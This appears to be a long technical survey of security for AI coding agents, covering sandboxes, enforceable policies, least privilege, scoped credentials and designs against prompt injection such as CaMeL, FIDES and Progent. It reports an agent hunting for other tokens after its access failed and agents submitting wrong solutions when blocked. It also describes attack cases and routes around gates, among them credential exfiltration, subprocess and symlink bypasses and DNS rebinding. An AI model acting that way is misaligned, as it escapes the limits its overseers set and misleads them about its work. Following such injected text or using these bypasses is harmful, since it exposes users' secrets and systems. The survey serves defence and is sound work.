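| Full virtual machine | A guest kernel | The hypervisor or its simulated hardware | Starting a whole system; less visibility from outside |

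NVIDIA prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel but says its guarantees may be weaker than those of full virtualization. It adds that the extra overhead of full virtualization is often modest compared with that of calling the model. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation.

Code inside a virtual machine cannot read or change host files that the host has not shared with it. This guarantee holds as long as the hypervisor and its simulated hardware have no exploitable flaw and no program on the host accesses those files on the code's behalf.

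The last condition has become more important in Cowork. Its first version ran the agent loop inside the virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the loop to the host, where the agent can still answer the user and help diagnose the fault, and kept code execution in the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some of them need to communicate with programs there. Anthropic judges that moving the loop has minimal effect on security, since the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs. It treats the MCP servers as software the user has chosen to install, so the guarantee no longer covers them.

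Isolation also makes the agent harder for companies to monitor. Their monitoring software on the host cannot see inside Cowork's virtual machine, and administrators have to collect its event logs afterwards.

A separate kernel does not restrict the access that the user grants on purpose. An agent in a virtual machine can still damage a writable project folder and use an allowed connection to leak anything it can read. In the example task, a virtual machine would help if the new package attacked the kernel, but not if the package put a flaw into the project's own code.

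### What a gate can enforce at all

Some requirements cannot be enforced by any gate. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor has information only about the current run up to the present moment, so it cannot take into account other possible runs or later steps.

Let σ stand for a run, a sequence of steps that may go on forever, and P(σ) for the statement that the run is acceptable. Schneider showed that a monitor of this type can enforce a policy only if three things are true:

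- The policy judges each run separately. A set of runs complies exactly when P(σ) is true of every run σ in the set.
- Later steps cannot repair a violation. If P is false of an opening sequence τ, it is false of every run that begins with τ.
- Every violation shows itself after finitely many steps. If P(σ) is false, P is already false of some finite opening part of σ.

Computer scientists call a policy of this type a safety property. The three requirements are necessary but not sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to observe and prevent the relevant step.

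"No process writes outside the project folder" and "no message goes out after the agent has read a secret file" are both safety properties. To enforce the second, which resembles one of Schneider's examples, a monitor has to record what the agent has read. A Claude Code permission rule can't enforce it because the rule applies to each call separately. A hook can enforce it if its script keeps its own record. The session transcript is a poor substitute for that record because Claude Code writes it with a delay, so the most recent steps may be missing.

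*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) compares defences with and without memory of earlier steps, using 12 attacks of five stages each. An idealised policy that judged every action on its own missed 4 attacks, while a monitor that tracked where data had come from across steps stopped all 12. The sample is small and the same team built both the attacks and the monitor, but the result fits Schneider's analysis that a sequence can break a policy even though each step is acceptable alone.

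"The agent eventually runs the tests" fails the third requirement, because at any moment the agent might still run them later. An engineer can often replace such a goal with a rule about order that a gate can enforce, such as "no pull request opens before the tests have passed".

The rule that the secret must not influence anything the agent sends fails the first condition, because checking it requires comparing runs with different secrets. A gate can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages once the agent has read the secret, which also blocks harmless messages. Information-flow rules are a more refined version of this trade-off.

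Someone has to translate "the agent does what the user wanted" into a condition on the agent's steps, and the translation may be wrong.

### The four conditions

The guarantees above have different wording, but they all rest on four conditions:

1. Every route to the protected action passes the gate.
2. The agent cannot alter the gate.
3. The rule expresses what its author meant.
4. The implementation is correct.

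The first two go back to James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. It described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or other programs against a record of what that program may use. Anderson required the mechanism to be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough to analyze and test completely. Keeping the mechanism small helps ensure that it is implemented correctly, because people can examine a small program thoroughly. These requirements do not ensure that the policy it enforces is right.

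#### Every route passes the gate

Rules in the harness often fail this condition because they don't cover subprocesses. According to NVIDIA, attackers commonly exploit this by having an approved tool start a restricted one. For example, Claude Code's rules against reading a file apply to the built-in file tools and to familiar commands such as `cat`, but not to a script that opens the file itself.

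The sandbox covers the script but not Claude Code's file tools, MCP servers and hooks, which all run outside it. A sandbox setting that blocks reading a file does not stop the built-in Read tool, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not restrict the built-in tool for fetching web pages. A permission rule that denies reading covers more, because Claude Code also copies it into the sandbox's configuration. In the example task, such a rule for the cloud credential would apply to the agent's file tools and, with the sandbox on, to the package's code. To cover MCP servers and hooks too, the developer has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's standalone sandbox program.

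A route can also lead through a program that nobody thinks of as part of the agent. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes a July 2026 report by the company Pillar Security that trusted programs outside the sandbox had acted on files that agents wrote inside it.

#### The agent cannot alter the gate

An agent that can edit its own settings can remove its own limits. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to the files that the harness loads settings, hooks and other code from, even inside the working folder. Users cannot exempt one of these files without turning off file isolation altogether. NVIDIA treats such protection as mandatory and argues that even a user's approval should not lift it. Claude Code's protection covers standard locations, so a team that keeps a hook's script elsewhere in the project has to protect that file itself.

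Whoever supplies a repository can undermine this condition before the agent does anything. The trust-dialog flaws in Claude Code, for example, let a stranger's settings file take effect before the user had trusted the folder. Claude Code now holds back a project's allow rules until the user accepts the dialog, but applies deny rules immediately because they can only restrict. Non-interactive runs, which are common in build pipelines, never show the dialog. For these runs, Anthropic advises operators to decide beforehand what an unfamiliar repository may run, and to disable its hooks if necessary.

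Precedence between settings files matters for the same reason. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could re-enable the retry outside the sandbox after the user had disabled it in their own settings, but now the user's setting overrides the project's.

Plug-ins can also introduce hooks and mods. Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code plug-in updates have no version pinning and no content hash, a digital fingerprint that would reveal a changed file. Anyone who reinstalls a plug-in gets whatever its main branch contains at that moment. A team that distributes its security hook as a plug-in therefore has to trust everyone who can change that branch.

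#### The rule expresses what its author meant

The clearest failure of this type is the upload from Claude Cowork to an attacker's Anthropic account. The allowlist permitted the upload because it included Anthropic's domain, which was listed only so that the product could call Anthropic's servers. Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which intercepts traffic to Anthropic and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine. This check has to run inside the machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests.

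An allow rule can permit more than the developer intended. In Claude Code, an allow rule for a command also lets the agent retry that command outside the sandbox without a prompt. A rule written to avoid routine prompts can therefore give the command full access to the machine. A separate ask rule for unsandboxed retries takes precedence and restores the prompt.

Rules about text are especially prone to this problem, because the author usually cares about what an action does, while the rule describes how it is written. Hegelich and colleagues tested two sets of fixed rules on 132 attacks and 120 harmless actions. A list of text patterns blocked 44% of the attacks, while checks on the files, processes and connections involved blocked 94%. Neither blocked any harmless actions. Both sets are deterministic, so the difference comes from what the rules describe.

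#### The implementation is correct

The small, purpose-built monitor blocked 94% of attacks at first, and 100% after the team audited its checks and repaired the gaps. The 100% figure shows that the repairs worked on known attacks, but the 94% figure is the better guide to how the monitor would perform against new ones.

A common error is to check one thing and act on another. For example, a file path may contain a symbolic link, an entry that points to a different location. Before version 2.1.268, a Claude Code deny rule whose path went through a linked folder did not apply when the agent used the folder's real path. Anthropic's advice from its work on Cowork is to follow all links before checking whether a path lies inside an authorised folder.

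Network names raise the same difficulty, because the address behind a name can change. Until version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name produced, including addresses on the developer's own machine. Codex checks the address before it allows a connection, but OpenAI acknowledges that this only reduces the risk of DNS rebinding. In that attack, a name leads to a harmless address during the check and a private one afterwards. To prevent it fully, the software would have to connect to the same address it checked. OpenAI recommends that anyone who expects this attack also use lower-level network controls.

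### Standard and custom components

Anthropic reports that across its three products, the hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor held, and the flaws appeared in the parts its engineers had built around them. It attributes this to capable attackers having tested the standard components for years, which is plausible. For this reason, Anthropic had concentrated its review on the newer parts before launching code execution in claude.ai, but a custom proxy still produced what it calls its most consequential incident.

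The evidence does not establish that standard components are safe. Anthropic describes a few incidents at one company and does not report how many serious attacks each component faced. A hypervisor may have held partly because attackers had easier options. NVIDIA counts kernel flaws among the risks that remain after its mandatory controls.

The proxy is also a doubtful example of poor custom engineering, because it applied its list correctly. A mature commercial proxy with the same list would have allowed the same upload. The trust-dialog flaws came from the order in which Claude Code ran its start-up steps, which no standard component could have determined. Both mistakes were in decisions specific to the product. Developers who replace custom code with standard code still have to make such decisions in a configuration file, and can still get them wrong.

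Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, later reported in July that researchers had shown how Claude Cowork could get past its isolation and reach files on a Mac, and that Anthropic had partly mitigated the problem. This would contradict Anthropic's finding if the hypervisor had failed, but not if the weakness lay in what the surrounding software shared or ran on the host.

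Despite these doubts, an engineer who needs to confine a process should use a mature sandbox or hypervisor rather than write one. The review time this saves is best spent on the shared folders, allowed domains and exceptions, because a hypervisor will enforce these settings even if they are badly chosen.

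## Least privilege

A gate enforces whatever limits its settings contain, so someone has to choose those limits well. The usual principle is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

A privilege is permission to perform a certain operation on a certain resource, such as reading one database. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) counts as an agent's privileges everything the agent can cause to happen, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. So an agent can have write access to a database without ever having seen the password, if one of its tools holds it.

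Isolation differs from least privilege because it concerns where code runs. An agent in a virtual machine is well isolated, but it can still release the product if the deployment token is stored in that machine. Sandboxes enforce some limits on privilege, such as which files a process can open, but the service that accepts a token determines what the token allows.

Approval is different from least privilege, because a developer who approves each use of a powerful token does not limit what the token can do. Saltzer and Schroeder had a separate term, "prescript", for a rule that brings in human judgement before access.

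*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of the ten main risks of AI agents, uses the related term "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains it as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Suppose two agents hold the same deployment token, but one has to ask before each release and the other can release without asking. They have the same privileges, but the second has more agency.

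### Lower cost, same probability

Let p be the probability that an agent attempts something harmful during a task, and D the most damage its access allows. The expected damage from the task is then at most p × D. Better training and injection detectors lower p, while least privilege lowers D and leaves p unchanged. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the principle primarily "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error".

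Withholding a credential from an agent can reduce the probability that the agent leaks it to zero. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent cannot leak a credential it was never given, however well it reasons or evades controls. Safeguards that rely on outsmarting the agent, by contrast, may weaken as models improve.

The value of p is also only approximately constant. Limits on what the agent reads can lower p, because an agent can't follow an instruction it never sees. GitHub, for example, shows its Copilot coding agent only those issue comments written by people with write access to the repository. But denying the agent access can raise p. The overeager agent in Anthropic's incident log started looking for other tokens because its own access had failed.

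### How to limit an agent's access

By default, a coding agent on a developer's machine acts under the developer's identity, so other systems can't give the agent and the developer different rights. An administrator can instead create a service account (an account for a program) and grant it only the rights the agent needs. Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents*, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, gives the example of an account with read-only access to a resource. Any attempt to write to the resource from that account fails, whatever the model outputs.

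A service account gives everyone who uses the agent the same access, including people who should have less. An agent that acts under its user's identity can't exceed that user's rights, but Google notes that the bundles of permissions a user can delegate are often broader than the agent needs. Anthropic considers it an open question which approach to use and thinks the answer may be a blend of the two.

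A separate identity also makes it easier to trace actions. GitHub's agent opens pull requests under its own name and credits the user who started the task. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026), each agent has its own key and uses it to sign every change to a database. Software in front of the database rejects changes without a valid signature. The signature proves which agent made a change and exposes later tampering, but it doesn't show whether the change was right. For example, an agent that an attacker has tricked into issuing a $10,000 refund would still sign it.

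A scoped token narrows access further, often for a single session. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older, broad type of token, which gives it roughly 40 tools across all of the user's repositories, 16 of which can make changes. Summarising one repository's open issues requires only two read-only tools, limited to that repository. Researchers reported an attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository made an agent read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token restricted to reading the one repository would have prevented this attack.

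Tokens should also expire. GitHub revokes its agent's token at the end of the session. Anthropic gives Cowork's virtual machine a token with reduced permissions for each session, and can revoke it without revoking the user's own. Expiry limits how long a stolen token is useful, but an attacker who controls the agent during the session can use the token until it expires.

Tokens can also spread between agents. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of a coding assistant whose powerful GitHub token leaks to a less privileged agent when one hands a task to the other. An attacker then gets the second agent to make a private repository public. Sotiropoulos recommends tokens that work only within one workflow.

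A scoped token helps little if the agent can also find the developer's other secrets. Programs in a sandbox often inherit these secrets through environment variables (settings that a process passes to the processes it starts) or can read them from files. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with no credentials and adding only those the task requires. Ideally, a credential broker, a separate program that holds the long-lived secrets, issues short-lived tokens on request. The agent then never has a secret that outlasts the task, although it can still misuse the tokens it receives.

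Read-only access is the simplest way to greatly reduce an agent's database privileges. Anthropic observes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access far more widely than one that writes to the production database. Google's sample code enforces this restriction in the query tool, which accepts only queries that begin with SELECT. These queries normally read data, but in some databases they can also call a stored function that changes it. A database account without write permission is safer because the database itself rejects the change.

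Tool servers often offer more tools than a task needs, and models are poor at ignoring the surplus. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which 6 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. Removing the surplus tools eliminates that choice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which to apply the principle:

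- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the chosen tool
- which arguments it may pass, such as a file path or a recipient
- how much of the result the model receives
- what authority a helper agent receives

Tool servers need their own limits because network restrictions may not cover them. For instance, GitHub's firewall for its coding agent automatically allows MCP traffic.

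### The example task with full and scoped access

In the example task, an agent with the developer's full access can reach every file on the machine, every repository the developer can open, the cloud credential, the deployment token and any network address.

With scoped access, the agent works in a sandbox on a fresh copy of the one repository, because the developer's project folder may contain secrets. Its token, which expires when the session ends, lets it read the issue, push a new branch and open a pull request. It can contact only GitHub and the package registry. The cloud credential and the deployment token are not in the sandbox.

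| Resource | Worst outcome with full access | Worst outcome with scoped access |
|---|---|---|
| The company's stored data | An attacker copies or deletes whatever the cloud credential opens | None |
| The released product | An attacker ships a hostile version to every customer | A flaw reaches customers if people merge and release it |
| Other repositories | An attacker publishes private code | None |
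| This repository | An attacker overwrites or deletes branches | An attacker opens a harmful pull request |
| The developer's machine | An attacker steals keys and deletes files | An attacker ruins a disposable copy of the project |
| The network | An attacker receives anything on the machine | An attacker receives what is in the sandbox |

Scoping the agent's access limits the damage from an injection, though the stranger's issue is just as likely to redirect the agent. With full access, one successful injection could lead to a breach of the company's data or an attack on its customers. The worst outcome left under scoped access is bad code, which the developer can't rule out by restricting access because the task is to change code.

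The limits also have to cover what the agent can get other systems to do. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) warns that permissions that look harmless individually can be dangerous together, and that an agent without access to something may be able to trigger a process that has it. In the example, if the build pipeline holds the deployment token and runs automatically on every pull request, the agent's code may get the token after all. To prevent this, GitHub doesn't run the pipeline on its own agent's pull requests until a person starts it.

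### Who decides what a task needs

The scoped access above suits one bug fix. The next task may be to repair a failing build or work in another repository. An administrator can set permissions for all of these tasks in advance and review and test them, but they will be broader than any single task requires.

Díaz and colleagues instead propose fitting permissions to the current task. Under their proposal, agents still must not raise their own privileges beyond what someone has explicitly authorised beforehand, and users must be able to inspect and revoke what they have delegated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for an agent's access to change as its task evolves, with explicit authorisation for any increase.

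Applying least privilege to an agent requires someone to write a policy for each task. A phone app's developer can specify its permissions, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent's task has only a user, who describes it in ordinary language and may know nothing about security.

Experts also grant more permissions than necessary. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. Their developers had granted 538,390 permissions, but the applications needed only 1,896, according to the paper's analysis tool. Wildcards, which grant whole families of permissions at once, inflate the number granted, so the medians better describe a typical application, which had nine permissions and needed one.

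A model could work out an agent's permissions instead. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can determine which permissions the task needs when it assigns it.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that does this for tool calls:

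1. A model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a policy. Each rule allows or forbids a tool, often only with certain arguments.
2. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the policy and refuses any call that no rule allows.
3. When a tool returns new information, the model may propose a revised policy.
4. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the two policies. A revision that permits nothing new takes effect at once, and any other revision needs approval.

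Progent applies a revised policy without approval only if the current policy already allows every tool call that the revised one allows. This guarantees that the set of allowed calls cannot grow without approval, as long as Progent checks every tool call against the policy.

The solver is necessary because legitimate and hostile requests for more access can arrive in the same way. In one example from the paper, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. The list requires the agent to read recent emails and send the user a summary on Slack, so the agent needs three more tools: one to read emails, one to look up the user's Slack name and one to post the message. One of those emails contains an injected order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would require a tool for sending email. The solver can't determine which request is legitimate, but it detects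 that both would expand the policy.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two prompt-injection benchmarks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. A simpler defence that removed whole tools, regardless of their arguments, stopped fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work.

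In these runs, every expansion was approved automatically to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% figure therefore measures how well the model wrote policies, not the effect of the guarantee against unapproved expansion. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion. Only 6% of revisions were expansions.

When a model writes the policy, Progent enforces it exactly, even if the policy is wrong. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The model's policy allowed these tools, so the check let the calls through as designed. Progent's guarantee covers only its deterministic enforcement, not the model's probabilistic choice of rules.

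These results may not carry over to coding tasks. Shi and colleagues also attached Progent to OpenHands, a coding agent, and attack success fell to around 1%, but the tasks came from AgentDojo. In those tasks, a rule can specify the allowed recipient of a tool call such as "send email". A coding agent mainly uses the shell, where the text of a command shows much less about its effects. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) adapted Progent to coding tasks with handwritten policies, such as allowing the agent to modify only the target file.

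*AgentBouncer* (2026) works at a lower level, checking each request a coding agent's tool call makes to open, run or delete a file. A model receives the task and decides whether each access is clearly necessary and whether it is harmful. It is instructed to refuse access to keys and tokens unless the task explicitly requires them. This can be more precise than a rule about commands, but the whole safeguard is probabilistic because a model decides whether to allow each action.

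### When the user supplies the attack

Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is benign. That assumption did not hold in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, in which an employee pasted a researcher's harmful prompt into Claude Code. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent read the employee's cloud credentials from a file and sent them to an outside address. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result does not show how often such prompts succeed in general.

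Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment work in this situation, because its model-based defences evaluate actions against the user's request. It adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

Permissions that a model derives from the request have the same weakness. The pasted prompt made reading the credentials part of the task, so a model writing the policy could have granted that access as a legitimate need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes more generally that a manipulated prompt may call for broader permissions than the user intends.

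A fixed limit on which files the agent could read would have kept it from reading the credentials. A fixed limit on network destinations would have let it read them but blocked the upload, as long as the attacker's address was not on the allowlist. Neither limit depends on why the agent acts or where its instructions come from. The source of instructions became relevant soon afterwards, when the team shared the prompt on its internal Slack and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack.

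A narrower credential would have reduced the damage from the leak, although it would not have prevented it. If the file had held a token that could read only one test database and expired within the hour, the attacker would have gained little. Task-specific permissions should therefore stay within fixed limits that no request can widen.

### Needs that nobody can list in advance

One objection to least privilege is that nobody knows beforehand what a coding agent will need. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that someone has to set a static policy before the agent decides what to run, but the safe policy often depends on information that only exists once the agent is running. For example, a bug may turn out to be in a second repository, or a test may need a service that nobody mentioned.

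The objection is right that exact needs are hard to predict, but the most dangerous privileges are often the easiest to rule out. The developer in the example can't predict which files the fix will touch, but can be sure it doesn't require permission to release the product. NVIDIA's guidance accordingly bans access to the most sensitive files permanently, allows work inside the project folder, permits a few specific exceptions, and refuses everything else unless the user approves it case by case.

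Progent's results also suggest that the first guess at a policy is often good enough. With the initial policy alone, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%, and the agent still completed its tasks. However, office tasks are probably more predictable than debugging, so an initial policy may work less well there.

Restrictions can make coding agents fail at tasks that are still solvable. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on a benchmark of command-line tasks under increasingly strict company policies, with scoped credentials, restricted networks and read-only files. The tasks were confirmed to be solvable even under the strictest policy, so that failures by the agent could be separated from tasks the policy made impossible. When the restrictions caused a failure, agents tended to continue until time ran out or deliver a wrong solution instead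 of stopping early. Clear refusals may help, such as Progent's, which give the reason a call was blocked and prompt the agent to try another way.

Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small baseline of access that it can temporarily extend, up to a limit set by its owner. Each extension expires, and every minute of it uses up part of a budget that refills over time. More powerful operations use the budget faster, for instance at a rate of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration.

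The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of privileges. It is multiplied by 1 / (1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the combination that the session has already acquired. One forbidden combination consists of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things. The multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The component that issues credentials always refuses to grant the third.

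The agent can see these prices when it plans, so it could choose a route that uses less of its budget or give back access it no longer needs. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested whether models would do this. They acknowledge that a model has no inherent reason to save its budget, so the credential issuer, which is outside the model, has to enforce the budget.

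## Separating trusted orchestration from untrusted content

Restricting an agent's access limits the actions that hostile text can trigger, but the agent that reads the text still directs every action the task allows. Some designs separate reading from directing. AWS recommends using one agent to orchestrate trusted actions and another to read untrusted content, and giving the reading agent read-only access to only what it needs.

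Read-only access stops the reading agent from changing or deleting anything directly. But the other agent needs a result from it, and that result can contain the attacker's instruction. The designs differ mainly in what they let the reading agent pass on and how they check it.

### Two simple rules

David C, who considers language models inherently easy to confuse, repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison, a software developer, and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that reads emails from strangers should therefore have no tool that its owner wouldn't give to a stranger.

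The rule fits the example task quite well. Anyone can read a public repository and propose a change from their own copy of it, so an agent that has read the stranger's issue could still do both, but it could not use the cloud credential or the deployment token. Its privileges have to stay reduced as long as the issue is in the prompt, normally until the session ends. If the prompt also contains text from other people, the agent should keep only the privileges that the stranger and all of those people have.

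Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits combinations of abilities instead. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously; at a minimum, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. In Meta's coding example, an internal agent can access and change production systems, so its designers filter out content by untrusted authors before it reaches the prompt. A person can readmit content that the filter wrongly excluded.

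An agent can also change which two properties it has partway through a session. For instance, it might research a problem on the internet without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it gets access to internal systems. A gate can enforce this order.

Removing the two credentials from the example task leaves an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state. Meta writes that an injection has no meaningful impact on such an agent as long as the agent has no access to sensitive data or systems. This is too optimistic for a coding agent unless the repository counts as a sensitive system, because the agent could add a flaw to software that other people run. If the repository counts, the task has all three properties, and someone has to review the pull request.

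Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers. Like least privilege, both rules specify where the limits should be, but other mechanisms have to enforce them.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a design with two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the models. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the design works like this:

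1. The privileged model requests the latest email.
2. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name `$VAR1`, and tells the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2` to the user.

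The privileged model never receives the email or the summary. Willison allows one exception, for results that the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

This design guarantees that untrusted text cannot choose which tools run, as long as the controller never shows that text to the privileged model and the user's request is trustworthy. The hostile prompt that an Anthropic employee pasted into Claude Code would have defeated this design, because it arrived as the user's request. Willison called the solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection.

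The design also leaves the content of each action open to attack. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows the planned steps but sends the document to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which defines such attacks formally, also finds that an injection can't add a tool call to a two-model design but can leak data by corrupting an answer.

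### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, addresses this weakness by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, before it has seen any outside data.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program one step at a time.
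3. When a step has to extract something from untrusted text, the program calls a quarantined model, which must answer in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value to record its source and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It might allow an email only if the recipient's address is trusted, and otherwise ask the user.

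Bob's address comes from the notes, so it inherits their untrusted tag, and the interpreter needs the user's approval before sending the document. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and too many approval requests would lead users to approve by reflex again.

The tracking also has to be complete. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two leaks in CaMeL. First, the interpreter tags a variable when a step that depends on a secret changes it, but not when the program skips that step. The unchanged, untagged variable can then reveal the secret. The second leak is outside the interpreter, in an ordinary Python loop that retries failed attempts. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

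To rule out such errors, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved a security theorem that holds for every program written in it, including those a model writes during a task. Roughly, the theorem guarantees that changing the untrusted or secret inputs does not change the probabilities of what the protected side receives, except by affecting whether the program finishes. A computer has checked the proof, which covers the same interpreter that runs the agents. The theorem makes an exception for endorsements, which are explicit steps where a program marks untrusted data as trusted.

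Keeping untrusted text away from the privileged model is enough only if the plan it writes doesn't let that text choose the agent's actions. In one test, the user asked a banking agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policies switched off, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined which tool ran. Two attacks succeeded this way, even though the privileged model never saw the file.

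### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language models, so their six patterns deliberately restrict what an agent can do.

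| Pattern | What the design does | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what the calls contain, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
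| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text, and the planner handles only references to the results | Corrupt a result |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into, for example, a database query | Distort the query |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply only the dual LLM pattern to a software engineering agent. A quarantined model reads third-party documentation and converts it into a formal description of the available functions, in a strict format that might limit names to 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive this conversion. The drawback is that the coding agent sees no explanations or examples.

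In the example task, this could work for the new package's documentation, but it would not work for the issue, because a bug report mostly describes in ordinary language what went wrong.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES lets the agent plan as it goes while software keeps a label on everything the agent reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines labels with two parts. The integrity part marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality part can be the set of people who may read it.

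When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is labeled untrusted if either piece is, and its permitted readers are R₁ ∩ R₂, the people who may read both pieces. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of the two.

Two policies then determine whether a tool call may run. The integrity policy allows a consequential action only if everything that influenced the decision to take it is trusted. The confidentiality policy allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

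An ordinary agent would become untrusted as soon as it read a stranger's email, and the integrity policy would block most of its later actions. FIDES avoids this by storing the email as a variable, as in Willison's design. The planner can pass the variable to a tool by name or have a quarantined model process it.

Some tasks require the planner to know something about the hidden content. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of actions solves it whatever the data turn out to be. Forwarding the latest three emails is data-independent, but creating a calendar event if one of them contains a meeting request is not, because the planner has to learn whether there was a request.

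For such cases, the quarantined model can give the planner a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, but it can still be false. Costa and colleagues accept such answers because one bit is unlikely to carry an injection, although this requires a looser policy than one that bans all untrusted influence. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels can miss a leak of this kind if they track data but not the choices a program makes based on that data. Every tool call then passes the check, even though the protected information determines which call runs.

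When its policies are enabled, FIDES guarantees that a tool that doesn't accept untrusted data won't run on the basis of text labelled untrusted. This holds as long as the labels are correct, every tool call goes through the policy check, and nobody grants an exception.

#### The release in Agent Framework

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Its example agent sorts GitHub issues. The developer labels issue text as untrusted and repository file contents as private. The tool for posting comments accepts only public information, and the tool for writing files won't run after the agent has read untrusted text.

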